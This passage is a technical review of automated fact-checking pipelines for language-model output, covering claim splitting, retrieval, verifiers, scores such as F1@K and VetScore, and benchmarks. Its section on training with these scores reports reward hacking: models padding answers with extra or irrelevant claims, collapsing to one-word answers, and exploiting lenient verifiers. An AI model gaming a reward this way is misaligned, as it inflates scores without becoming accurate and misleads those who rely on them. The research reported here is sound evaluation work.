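Random labels came closer to the human score than labels from Inst-LLAMA, a small open model, although the random labels were much worse on individual facts. Random labels always produce a score of about 50, which happened to be near the human score in this case. But they were 21.5 points off for PerplexityAI's biographies, where the human score was 71.5.

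ChatGPT gave the most accurate individual verdicts, but most of its mistakes were approvals of unsupported facts, which inflated the score. Inst-LLAMA with a word-level check made more mistakes, but they were more evenly split between wrong approvals and wrong rejections, so more of them cancelled out. The word-level check hides each word of a fact in turn and uses another model to estimate how likely that word is, given the source. A fact passes only if both Inst-LLAMA and the check approve it. Inst-LLAMA alone accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, but the word-level check rejected it using a passage that described him as a Canadian architect.

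A biased verifier can still rank models correctly if its bias is about the same for all of them. Without the word-level check, Inst-LLAMA overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17.1 points and PerplexityAI's by only 0.1, so it ranked ChatGPT first, although PerplexityAI had the highest human score. Its estimate for PerplexityAI was almost perfect, but its individual verdicts were poor, with an F1 of 51.1 for unsupported facts. Anyone who wants to use a verifier to correct texts therefore needs to know its accuracy on individual claims.

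### From claims back to sentences and answers

To show readers where an error is, the pipeline must connect each verdict to words in the original text. RT4CHART extracts claims one sentence at a time and records which sentence each came from, so its highlights are often too broad. On RAGTruth-Enhance, they covered 58.6% of the hallucinated text, but only 39.9% of what they covered was hallucinated. Lettuce, a small model trained to label words directly, covered only 29.4% of the hallucinated text, but 72.7% of what it highlighted was hallucinated.

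Abdallah and El-Beltagy (2025) aim for shorter highlights in *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. GPT-4o copies the exact words behind each claim and later picks out the part that conflicts with the evidence. A program then finds that part in the answer and records where it starts and ends. Repeated words could cause errors. In the Curie passage, the conflicting word, "Physics", appears twice, and a program that took the first match would highlight the use that is factually correct. To avoid this, the program would need to search only the sentence that the claim came from.

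The strictest rule is to flag a whole answer if any claim fails, as RT4CHART and FacTool do. This makes sense when one error could do serious harm, but it causes many false alarms in long answers. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims, all true, passes with probability $0.97^{30}$, or about 40%. The rule therefore flags about 60% of such answers. To flag no more than 10%, the verifier could wrongly reject only about 0.35% of true claims.

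FacTool with GPT-4 wrongly flags 15% of correct claims on ordinary questions. If these errors were independent, fewer than one in 100 fully correct answers with 30 claims would pass with no claim flagged. The actual share would be somewhat higher because errors tend to cluster, for instance when one missing page affects several claims.

The strict rule does help catch answers with several errors. If a verifier detects 60% of false claims, it flags an answer containing three of them at least 94% of the time, again assuming independence. A pipeline could reduce false alarms by requiring two failed claims, or by rechecking a failed claim before flagging the answer, but it would miss more answers with a single error.

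### F1@K: counting how much an answer says

F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, combines factual precision with a simple measure of factual recall, so very short answers lose marks. Let $S$ be the number of supported claims in an answer, $|C|$ the number of claims extracted from it, and $K$ the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

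An answer with no supported claims scores zero. For each kind of text, VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims per answer across all the models. The table shows two answers with $K = 32$.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 claims supported | 24/30 = 0.80 | 24/32 = 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 of 5 claims supported | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/32 = 0.16 | 0.27 |

The VeriScore paper calls $S$ the number of supported claims, but its formula for $S$ also divides by $|C|$. $S$ has to be the plain count, because using the formula as written would divide by the number of claims twice and give the first answer a precision of less than 3%.

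*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) prints a different formula for recall, which divides the total number of claims, supported or not, by $K$. With $K = 100$, an answer with ten claims, all supported, would score 0.18, and adding ten false claims would raise the score to 0.29. The paper's published scores closely match the version that counts only supported claims, so the printed formula is probably a misprint too.

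Recall in F1@K depends on the number of true claims, regardless of whether a reader needs them. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that mentions she lost her place in the line of succession but doesn't explain how she regained it and became queen. Adding any other true claim about her would raise recall as much as adding the missing explanation.

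Amatya and colleagues found that changing $K$ affected results more than any of the five training methods they compared. VeriScore sets $K$ from the answers being compared, so adding a few models that write long answers can lower the other models' scores.

### The reward for length and padding

As long as an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|C| + K}$$

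Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. That threshold is about 14% for the answer that scores 0.27 and about 39% for the one that scores 0.77. Training a model to maximise F1@K would therefore reward some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise, so a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there.

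Adding obvious claims is an even safer way to raise the score. The Curie passage has a precision of 6/7, or 86%. Adding that Warsaw is a city, that physics is a science and that Henri Becquerel was a person would raise it to 9/10, or 90%, without correcting the passage's error or making it more useful.

*Core* (2024) shows that popular pipelines often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It proposes a module that fits into an existing pipeline and selects claims that are informative and different from one another. Pipelines with the module were less likely to give high scores to repetitive or uninformative text. Kartáč and colleagues object that discarding claims is risky in medicine, where the filter could remove one that matters.

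A claim can also be informative but irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues removed such claims from the answers of models trained for accuracy. Precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers, so these claims had been raising the scores. FActScore's human annotators counted irrelevant facts against a model, but the automatic measures that Amatya and colleagues examined credit any claim the evidence supports.

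### Weighting claims by risk

Most scores treat a wrong drug dose and a wrong publication year as equally serious. VetScore, which checks veterinary answers against the excerpts they cite, gives more weight to dangerous claims. A language model rates each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. The rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is actually correct. If $w_i$ is the rating of claim $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 when the excerpts support the claim and 0 otherwise, the score is

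$$1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}\,(1 - v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as a claim rated 1. Suppose a passage contains a drug dose rated 5 and four background facts rated 1. The passage scores 7% if only the dose is unsupported and 98% if only one background fact is unsupported. Without weights, it would score 80% in both cases.

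To test the method, veterinary experts labelled 4,986 claims for support and harm. They agreed less about harm than about support. Kartáč and colleagues combined the experts' labels using the same formulas and compared the results with VetScore's. The weights did not bring VetScore's percentage score closer to the experts'. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the correlation across whole answers was 0.77 with weights and 0.79 without. Weights did improve the correlation for a different measure, the total weight of a passage's unsupported claims, from 0.67 to 0.74.

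That total may be more useful in practice, since a vet needs to know how much unsupported and dangerous advice a passage contains. But nobody asked the experts to rate whole passages, so the test doesn't show that the formula weighs a dangerous claim against several harmless ones as they would.

### Training models on the score

Weaknesses in a score matter more when developers use it as a reward in training, because the model can learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking.

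Huang and Chen trained models to produce answers with a high F1@100. Answers from Gemma-2B, a small open model, went from an average of 66.8 claims to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 86.5. Length alone could account for this gain in F1@100, since 135 claims at the old precision would include about 105 supported ones, enough for full recall. The answers' helpfulness rating also rose, from 4.4 to 5.7 out of 10, so they were not just padded. For Llama 3 8B, which already wrote long answers, precision improved more, from 71.9% to 78.5%.

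Amatya and colleagues tested their five training methods on two sets of long answers and two of short ones. Only two results, both on long answers, were significantly better than those of the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. One method, FactGRPO, rewards a model partly with $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims and $S$ is the number supported. If 80% of the claims are supported, an answer with five claims scores 0.67 and one with 50 scores 0.78. After training with FactGRPO, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. Another method, FAITH, uses rewards designed for short questions, and the model trained with it answered long-form prompts with a single word.

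A lenient verifier makes the problem worse. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a test where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A model trained against a lenient verifier learned to pad its output. By the end of training, the verifier gave that output a score of 0.940, while its true faithfulness had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

A better verifier reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two models that judged whether medical and scientific answers met a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges 76% to 82% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B the gap was smaller, but the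 model in training still learned to get credit that the panel would have refused.

Verdicts may be more useful for teaching a model which of its own statements to trust. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to check each step of a model's reasoning, then trained the model to label its steps as reliable or unreliable and to base its final answer on the reliable ones. The table compares this method with using VeriScore directly as a reward, with scores averaged over five benchmarks.

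| Model | Before training | VeriScore as reward | Labelled reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Labelling the steps worked better for all four models, while the direct reward clearly helped only Llama and, to a lesser extent, the largest Qwen model. But Luo and colleagues also used VeriScore to measure the results, so any error it consistently overlooks would have gone unnoticed in both training and testing.

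## Which stage causes the errors?

Each stage works on the previous stage's output, and later stages usually can't repair an earlier mistake, a problem called error propagation. For example, if the splitter turns a claim about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize into one about "a Nobel Prize", the query, evidence and verdict will all concern the wrong claim.

Suppose that decomposition succeeds for 95% of claims, query generation for 90%, retrieval for 85% and verification for 91%. If errors at each stage are independent, the share of claims for which all four succeed is

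$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.91 \approx 0.66$$

About a third of claims are therefore mishandled in at least one stage, although no single stage fails more than 15% of the time. By the same calculation, perfect retrieval would raise the share of claims handled correctly throughout to 78%, compared with 73% for a perfect verifier.

### Why the calculation can mislead

Errors at different stages are rarely independent. For example, a claim about an obscure person is harder to write a query for, harder to find evidence on and harder to judge. With the same four success rates, all the stages would succeed for 85% of claims if the failures overlapped as much as possible, and for 61% if no claim failed at more than one stage.

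A failed stage also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. A verifier with two labels and no useful evidence might still guess correctly half the time, in which case 83% of the verdicts would be right. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the splitter drops "second" from the false claim that Curie's second prize was in Physics, the shortened claim is true. If the verifier then wrongly rejects the shortened claim, the pipeline still flags the right sentence.

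In a test by Pavlíček and colleagues, losing evidence did not change the number of correct verdicts. They used 128 claims that annotators had found true or false using Wikipedia. When their pipeline searched small, hand-picked collections, the verifier received complete evidence for 127 of the claims. When it searched all of Wikipedia, that number fell to 109, but 101 verdicts were correct in both cases. Other passages may have been enough to judge the claims, or the model may have guessed correctly.

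Accuracy still fell sharply overall, because of 65 other claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The verifier got 49 of these right with the small stores and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. The larger collection contained pages on the subjects of these claims, and the verifier usually gave a definite verdict. The change in retrieval led to these errors, but a more cautious verifier could have avoided many of them, so it isn't obvious which stage caused them.

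### Tracing faults in FLEEK and JointCQ

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues examined 30 cases in which FLEEK, running on GPT-3, made a wrong decision. Fact extraction produced about 49% of the errors they found. It missed some triples, invented others, and broke the links between details of the same event. The step that compares a claim with the retrieved answer also caused many of the errors.

They also traced 54.1% of FLEEK's wrong revisions to earlier stages. Since 27.3% of all revisions were wrong, the revision step itself introduced errors into about 12.5% of all revisions.

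The breakdown doesn't show how many wrong decisions better extraction would have corrected. Measuring that would require correcting the triples and rerunning the later stages, since a corrected triple could still lead to a bad search or a wrong comparison.

Xu and colleagues came to a similar view about JointCQ by checking its last stage. They sampled 100 claims with their search results and labelled each claim using only those results. They judged 93 verifiable, and the verifier's labels matched theirs on 85 of these (91.4%). From this they infer that the earlier stages are the bottleneck.

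The evidence for that inference is weak. The agreement rate leaves out the seven claims with insufficient evidence, where a verifier is most likely to guess. Taking the search results as given is a sensible way to isolate the verifier, but it provides no error rates for the other stages to compare with the verifier's.

An error rate of 8.6% per claim also leads to a higher error rate per sentence when sentences contain several claims. JointCQ makes about five model calls per answer, one of which writes the claims and queries, so it probably verifies about four claims. Answers average fewer than two sentences, so each sentence contains at least two claims on average. If the verifier's errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 16% of sentences with two claims. The whole pipeline mislabelled about 20% of English sentences and 24% of Chinese ones. Some wrong verdicts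 don't change a sentence's label, but the verifier could still account for much of the pipeline's error.

JointCQ's ablations show that better queries help, but Xu and colleagues didn't run the same comparison with a stronger verifier. They used a 14-billion-parameter model to save money and thought larger ones might do better.

### Correcting the claims and running the rest again

When evaluating VetScore, their checker for veterinary answers, Kartáč and colleagues examined how it had split 120 passages into claims. Most passages were about a sentence long, and the researchers found faults in 11 of the splits. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a passage only partly split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced uninformative claims. The researchers found no invented or missing claims.

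They then corrected the 11 faulty splits by hand and ran the later stages again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of those passages changed by 0.07 on average, and only three changed by more than 0.1. Averaged over all 120 passages, the change was 0.006. These changes in score are better evidence than a count of faults, because they show how much the faults affected the result.

Decomposition may still be harmful in other pipelines. VetScore's splitter sees all the text since the last heading, and its verifier receives the cited excerpts directly. VetScore doesn't run a search, so a claim that has lost a name or a date can't lead it to the wrong page. FLEEK depended on an older model, had to produce triples in a strict format, and then used those triples to write its questions. Given these designs, it is plausible that decomposition had little impact in VetScore and accounted for a high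 share of the faults in FLEEK.

### Benchmarks that label every stage

Most test collections record only whether a claim or an answer is true. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) also includes labels for the intermediate steps. Ten annotators worked through 94 ChatGPT answers in eight steps, from splitting the text to writing a corrected answer. They identified 661 claims worth checking and labelled five retrieved passages for each. The table shows how well automatic methods did at four of the steps.

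| Step | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Factual sentences that ChatGPT and the annotators split into the same number of claims | 211 of 277 |
| Choosing what to check | Factual sentences that ChatGPT wrongly rejected as not worth checking | 46 of 277 |
| Retrieval | Claims that annotators could judge from the five passages | 439 of 661 |
| Verification | F1 for false claims, best checker | 0.63 |

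The decomposition result is probably too favorable, because the annotators edited ChatGPT's splits instead of starting from scratch. Retrieval looks weak, since more than half of the retrieved passages were irrelevant and the annotators had to search by hand for a third of the claims. By calculation, the passages were insufficient more often for false claims (76 of 159, or 48%) than for true ones (125 of 472, or 26%).

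Factcheck-GPT, the pipeline that Wang and colleagues built with GPT-4 and Google, was the best checker. It caught 80% of the false claims, although annotators could judge only about half of the false claims from the retrieved passages. If Factcheck-GPT retrieved similar evidence, it must have flagged many false claims without finding anything that refuted them. That would also help explain why 48% of its warnings were wrong. A score for errors caught would not show these failed searches.

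These results describe models from 2023, and most of the answers were chosen because they seemed to contain many errors. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 16 later models on claims that require several facts to verify. Each model split the claims, summarized evidence and wrote a verdict with reasons. Four judge models then compared the outputs from each stage, two models at a time, and each model's wins and losses determined its rating.

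Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate verdicts, at 66.5%, but ranked fourth overall, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with 55.1%. Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a model handles the whole process. But the ratings measure which output the judges preferred, so we can't tell from them whether a better split or summary would have changed a verdict. The test of retrieval is also limited, because the program searches for the original claim and passes on only the top result's title and snippet. The models never write a query or choose a source.

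### Errors with the evidence in hand

Another approach is to supply good evidence and see which errors remain. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with small evidence stores for 228 claims, including 100 real-world claims from the AVeriTeC collection. The pipeline gave the wrong result for 62 of them. In 56 of these cases, the verifier had received all the evidence that the annotators considered necessary. Incomplete evidence caused two of the other errors, and technical failures caused four.

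The stores made searching easy, so verification may not be the main problem in ordinary use. But even with perfect retrieval, this pipeline would be wrong on about a quarter of the claims. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter verifier, the same size as the one in Pavlíček and colleagues' main test, had sufficient evidence but was still wrong on 114 of 300 claims (38%). A third of those errors were on claims whose correct label was "conflicting evidence".

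Some of the errors in Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline came from a rule check that runs after the verifier answers, a step that a four-stage diagram leaves out. A program changes the verdict to "not enough information" if the verifier's reply breaks any of several rules. Of 33 true or false claims that ended with this label despite complete evidence, the verifier chose it for 15 and the program imposed it on the other 18.

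One of these claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The verifier's written reasoning correctly stated that the evidence refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". The program found no supporting passage and replaced the verdict with another wrong one.

Another rule required an extra review of claims that report what someone said. It flagged the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. The reviews overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. Together, the rules reduced correct verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65 and made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

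### Changing one stage at a time

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about which stage causes the errors. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 with the same instructions but different evidence. The retrieved evidence came from TF-IDF, an old keyword method that gives more weight to rare words.

| Evidence | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
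|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved with TF-IDF | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Chosen by annotators | 87.3% | 70.9% |

The paper attributes the 49-point gap between retrieved and human-chosen evidence on AVeriTeC to retrieval, since nothing else changed. That is reasonable for this set-up, but the first row, which shows the results without evidence, complicates it. Compared with no evidence, human-chosen evidence led to only four more correct verdicts, while retrieved evidence led to 27 fewer. Claude could judge most of the claims from memory but stopped doing so when it received poor passages.

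That is a fault only if the verifier may use its own knowledge, in which case it should have ignored the useless passages. A verifier that must judge only by the evidence should answer "not enough evidence" when the passages are useless, even if the test counts this as an error. Claude may also have seen some of these claims during training, which would inflate the scores in the first row. A modern search method would probably narrow the gap, so 49 points is a poor estimate of what a current pipeline would gain from better retrieval.

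Experiments with different splitters show that the effect of one stage also depends on the next. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* trained a splitter using feedback from a 7-billion-parameter version of the verifier MiniCheck. With that verifier, replacing FActScore's splitter with the trained one raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported text) from 65.5 to 71.8, averaged over six tests.

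Keeping the trained splitter but changing the verifier to another small model, ClearCheck, lowered the average to about 60. Most of the drop came from the long Microsoft Copilot answers, where the score fell from 59.2 to 18.7. ClearCheck rejected too many claims, and these answers had about 30 claims each. On the same answers, ClearCheck scored higher (24.9) with claims from an untrained splitter. A developer who tested splitters with only one of these verifiers could therefore pick the wrong splitter for the other verifier.

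### An experiment to find the weakest stage

None of these studies replaced every stage of the same pipeline in turn. A developer could have people produce the correct output for one stage, feed it into the otherwise unchanged pipeline, measure how the verdicts change, and repeat this for each stage. The table gives invented results for 200 sentences.

| Version of the pipeline | Sentences judged correctly |
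|---|---|
| Fully automatic | 150 |
| People write the claims | 158 |
| People write the queries | 154 |
| People choose the evidence | 170 |
| People judge the automatically retrieved evidence | 162 |

In this example, the developer should start with the evidence. Better queries alone would fix only four sentences, so the developer should look at the knowledge source and at how the pipeline selects passages. The results are given per sentence because human-written claims won't match the automatic ones, so the two sets can't be compared claim by claim. People who haven't seen the pipeline's output should assign the correct labels.

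The gains from replacing each stage with human work can't be added up to show each stage's share of the errors. People who choose the evidence also bypass bad queries, so the gains in those two rows overlap. When a sentence has both poor evidence and an unreliable verifier, the pipeline may keep misjudging it until both improve, so replacing one stage at a time would make both look unimportant. Testing pairs of replacements would reveal such cases. Four stages give 16 possible combinations, including the fully automatic version, and most can reuse the same human work.

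The developer should first run the automatic version at least twice. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run with identical inputs to the verifier, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, but the number of correct verdicts changed by only one in each of their three datasets. Because totals can hide such changes, it is more informative to count how many verdicts each replacement corrects and how many it makes wrong. If 20 sentences change between correct and incorrect, at least 15 must change in the same direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

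The human work is manageable for a small test. Using a purpose-built tool, Factcheck-Bench's annotators took 15 to 30 minutes for each answer of 50 to 150 words. Its answers average just over three sentences, so 200 sentences would take one person roughly 15 to 30 hours. Adding a second annotator to catch mistakes would double the total hours.

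## Does splitting text into claims improve accuracy?

Splitting a text into claims makes the final judgement more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. The result depends on the length of the text, the quality of the splits, the verifier, the evidence and the rule for combining verdicts.

The argument for splitting is that a verifier can easily overlook a false detail among true ones, such as the wrong field for the second prize in the Marie Curie passage. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* makes the related point that a reader can't tell from a "half-true" verdict which parts of a political statement are true.

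The argument against splitting is that every extra claim requires another model call and gives the pipeline another chance to omit a name, find the wrong page or misread the evidence. Splitting can also lose the link between two statements, as with the sentence about Mars's mass and rotation.

### Locating an error or judging the whole text

An editor needs to know which words to change, while a filter that blocks unreliable answers only needs a correct verdict on each answer as a whole. A pipeline can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other. Suppose a passage gives the right year for Curie's second Nobel Prize but the wrong field. A pipeline that flags only the year correctly labels the passage as containing an error, but it points the editor to the wrong word.

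RT4CHART's lead over a single prompt, for example, was much larger for locating errors than for identifying the answers that contained them.

Most experiments on splitting measure only the accuracy of the verdict on the whole text. Even when splitting lowers that accuracy, it may still help someone who wants to correct the text.

### Early tests

*MiniCheck* compared split and unsplit claims in 2024, using documents that came with the test data. The split version typically divided a claim into two to four facts and accepted it only if the document supported all of them. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6%. For seven smaller verifiers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. Splitting also roughly doubled the cost of the GPT-4 test, to $212, and multiplied time and cost by two to four depending on the dataset.

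The paper advises against splitting claims for verification unless doing so clearly improves accuracy. It adds that a pipeline may still need separate claims to search for evidence, a use this test didn't cover.

Claims about numbers seem well suited to splitting, because an amount, a date and a comparison can each be wrong. V, Anand and colleagues (2024) introduced QuanTemp, a collection of real-world numerical claims, and tried several methods on it, including some that split claims. The best method reached a macro-F1 of only 58.32, but that score doesn't show how much splitting contributed.

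Splitting would probably not fix some errors on numerical claims. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, describe "reasoning drift", in which a model starts with correct reasoning but abandons it after misreading the evidence. They estimate that it affects about 34% of QuanTemp's claims. One claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home more than 400 billion shillings in 2021, a record. One source confirmed the amount and another gave it as $3,718 million, which is about the same, but the model treated the two figures as conflicting. A shorter claim containing only the amount would have led to the same two sources.

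Their remedy is to generate several lines of reasoning and have a trained model choose the best one. They do this only for claims that seem complex, which raised performance by 18.8% over a single attempt. In their training data, they label a claim simple if the model can judge it correctly without splitting it. The "complex" group includes both claims that the model judged correctly after splitting and claims that it still got wrong, so the label doesn't identify the claims that splitting helps.

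### Longer texts and weaker verifiers

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) ran the same pipeline with and without splitting to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They used three splitters and three verifiers. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of their four test sets: single claims from Wikipedia, and ChatGPT answers that average 67 tokens. WiCE is a splitter designed for Wikipedia claims, and AlignScore is a small verifier.

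| Text and verifier | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and long texts, and to hurt strong verifiers and short claims. They explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity $k$, where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original text and $k_d$ the average complexity of its pieces. Let $e$ be the error rate of one search, and $E$ the combined error rate from splitting and from all the searches. Splitting helps when

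$$A(k_d)(1 - E) > A(k_o)(1 - e)$$

Suppose $e$ is 5% and $E$ is 20%. If splitting raises a weak verifier's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the pipeline's accuracy rises from 57% to 64%. If splitting raises a strong verifier's accuracy only from 85% to 90%, the pipeline's accuracy falls from 81% to 72%.

The formula illustrates the trade-off but can't predict results, because Hu, Long and Wang didn't measure the error rates. It also equates accuracy on individual pieces with accuracy on the whole text, although one wrong verdict on a piece can change the label of the whole text.

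Their most detailed test varied the length of the text and the number of pieces separately. They combined one to nine single-sentence claims from Microsoft Copilot answers, then had GPT-4o split each combination into a fixed number of pieces.

| Sentences in the text | F1 without splitting | Best F1 with splitting | F1 with nine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 (two pieces) | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 (three pieces) | 0.79 |
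| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 (three or four pieces) | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 (six pieces) | 0.62 |

This is good evidence that the best number of pieces grows with the length of the text, and that using too many can cancel the benefit of splitting. At every length, the highest score came from splitting the text into no more pieces than it had sentences. FActScore, by comparison, found more than four facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies.

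A second test of length is less convincing. Hu, Long and Wang added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim but kept the claim's original label, even though an added sentence might have been unsupported. Without splitting, MiniCheck's balanced accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting raised the lower figure by at most one percentage point.

The distinction between strong and weak verifiers is also less clear than their summary suggests. On ChatGPT answers, VeriScore's splitter helped GPT-4o-mini about as much as it helped MiniCheck, even though GPT-4o-mini was the stronger verifier. In the *MiniCheck* experiment, the weakest of the seven small verifiers lost 3.3 points and the second-weakest lost 1.9.

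The measured gain from splitting also depends on the metric. Splitting ChatGPT answers raised MiniCheck's F1 by almost 20 points but raised its balanced accuracy by at most two. If F1 counts supported answers as the positive class, as seems likely, splitting mainly made MiniCheck label more answers as supported, including false ones.

Bad splits caused much of the harm. FActScore's splitter often broke simple facts into redundant or vague claims, such as "one factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't name the aircraft, the Su-57 fighter jet. VeriScore's splitter more often left information out. When a model reviewed the splits for such errors and revised them, balanced accuracy with FActScore's splitter and GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0% on ChatGPT answers, slightly above the 65.3% without splitting.

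The split version also searches more than the unsplit version, because it runs a separate search for every claim instead of using the whole text as one query. One search is unlikely to find evidence on every detail of a long answer. Splitting may therefore help with long texts because it finds more evidence, even if the verifier could judge the whole text just as well given the same evidence.

### Does each claim need its own evidence?

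Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested the role of evidence without running a search. They used PHEMEPlus, a collection of rumours that spread on Twitter during breaking news and news articles related to them. They split 399 complex rumours into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim and highlighted the sentences that justified the label.

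The model Qwen3-14B then judged each rumour as a whole. Its prompt contained the rumour with either all the evidence or a list of the rumour's claims. Some versions of the list repeated the full evidence after every claim, while others gave each claim only its own highlighted sentences. Some versions also included the annotators' verdict on each claim.

| Claims in the prompt | Evidence | Annotators' verdicts included | Macro-F1 |
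|---|---|---|---|
| No | Full set | No | 0.564 |
| Yes | Full set, repeated for each claim | No | 0.581 |
| Yes | Full set, repeated for each claim | Yes | 0.587 |
| Yes | Matched to each claim | No | 0.549 |
| Yes | Matched to each claim | Yes | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasise the gain of 0.0625 in the last row, which they attribute to matching the evidence to the claims. But the prompt in that version also gave the correct verdict on every claim, which a real pipeline wouldn't have. Without those verdicts, matched evidence scored lower than no splitting. On balanced accuracy, matched evidence alone did slightly better than no splitting (62.2% versus 60.7%). The experiment therefore shows that matched evidence and correct verdicts help together, but not that matched evidence is enough on its own.

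In a more realistic version, Qwen predicted the claim verdicts itself. Macro-F1 was then 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 when the prompt repeated the full set of evidence. A wrong verdict seems to lower the score less when the right sentences are next to it. These scores come from a smaller portion of the test data, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

Akhter and colleagues also suggest that a model that predicts verdicts should abstain when unsure. A graph-based model labelled 35% of the claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen, and was less accurate overall. Yet its verdicts led to similar final scores, 0.584 with matched evidence and 0.442 with the full set. Abstaining may have limited the effect of its lower accuracy, but the graph model's scores varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak evidence.

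Two other collections, MMM-Fact and COVID-Fact, had no matched evidence or human verdicts on the separate claims. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, adding the list of claims and repeating the evidence lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact, the same change lowered it from 0.737 to 0.725, a drop that could be due to chance.

Unmatched evidence can't fully explain the loss on MMM-Fact, because the same kind of prompt slightly raised the score on PHEMEPlus. Each MMM-Fact claim came with six to ten sources. Splitting it produced about two smaller claims, and repeating all the sources for each one roughly doubled the evidence in the prompt. The extra length may have caused some of the loss. Repeating the evidence without listing the smaller claims would have tested this.

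The experiment also differs from an ordinary pipeline in that one model read everything together and made the final judgement. Ordinarily, the verifier judges each claim separately and a program combines the verdicts.

### How the pipeline combines the verdicts

The same splitter can look helpful or harmful depending on how the verdicts on the parts are combined. In CREDENCE, Tran and colleagues report that splitting improved fact-checking in a test that draws on five existing collections. They describe labeling the original claim by majority vote among its parts. This suits a noisy verifier, but it can hide a single hallucination.

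The table compares it with the strict rule that every claim must pass. The comparison assumes a sentence with three claims and a verifier that has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about each one.

| Sentence | Correct verdicts under the strict rule | Correct verdicts under the majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 73% | 97% |
| One of the three claims is false | 92% | 17% |

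On a test with mostly true sentences, the majority rule would make splitting look excellent even though the pipeline missed most of the errors. Results under this rule are weak evidence of whether splitting helps find one false detail among true ones.

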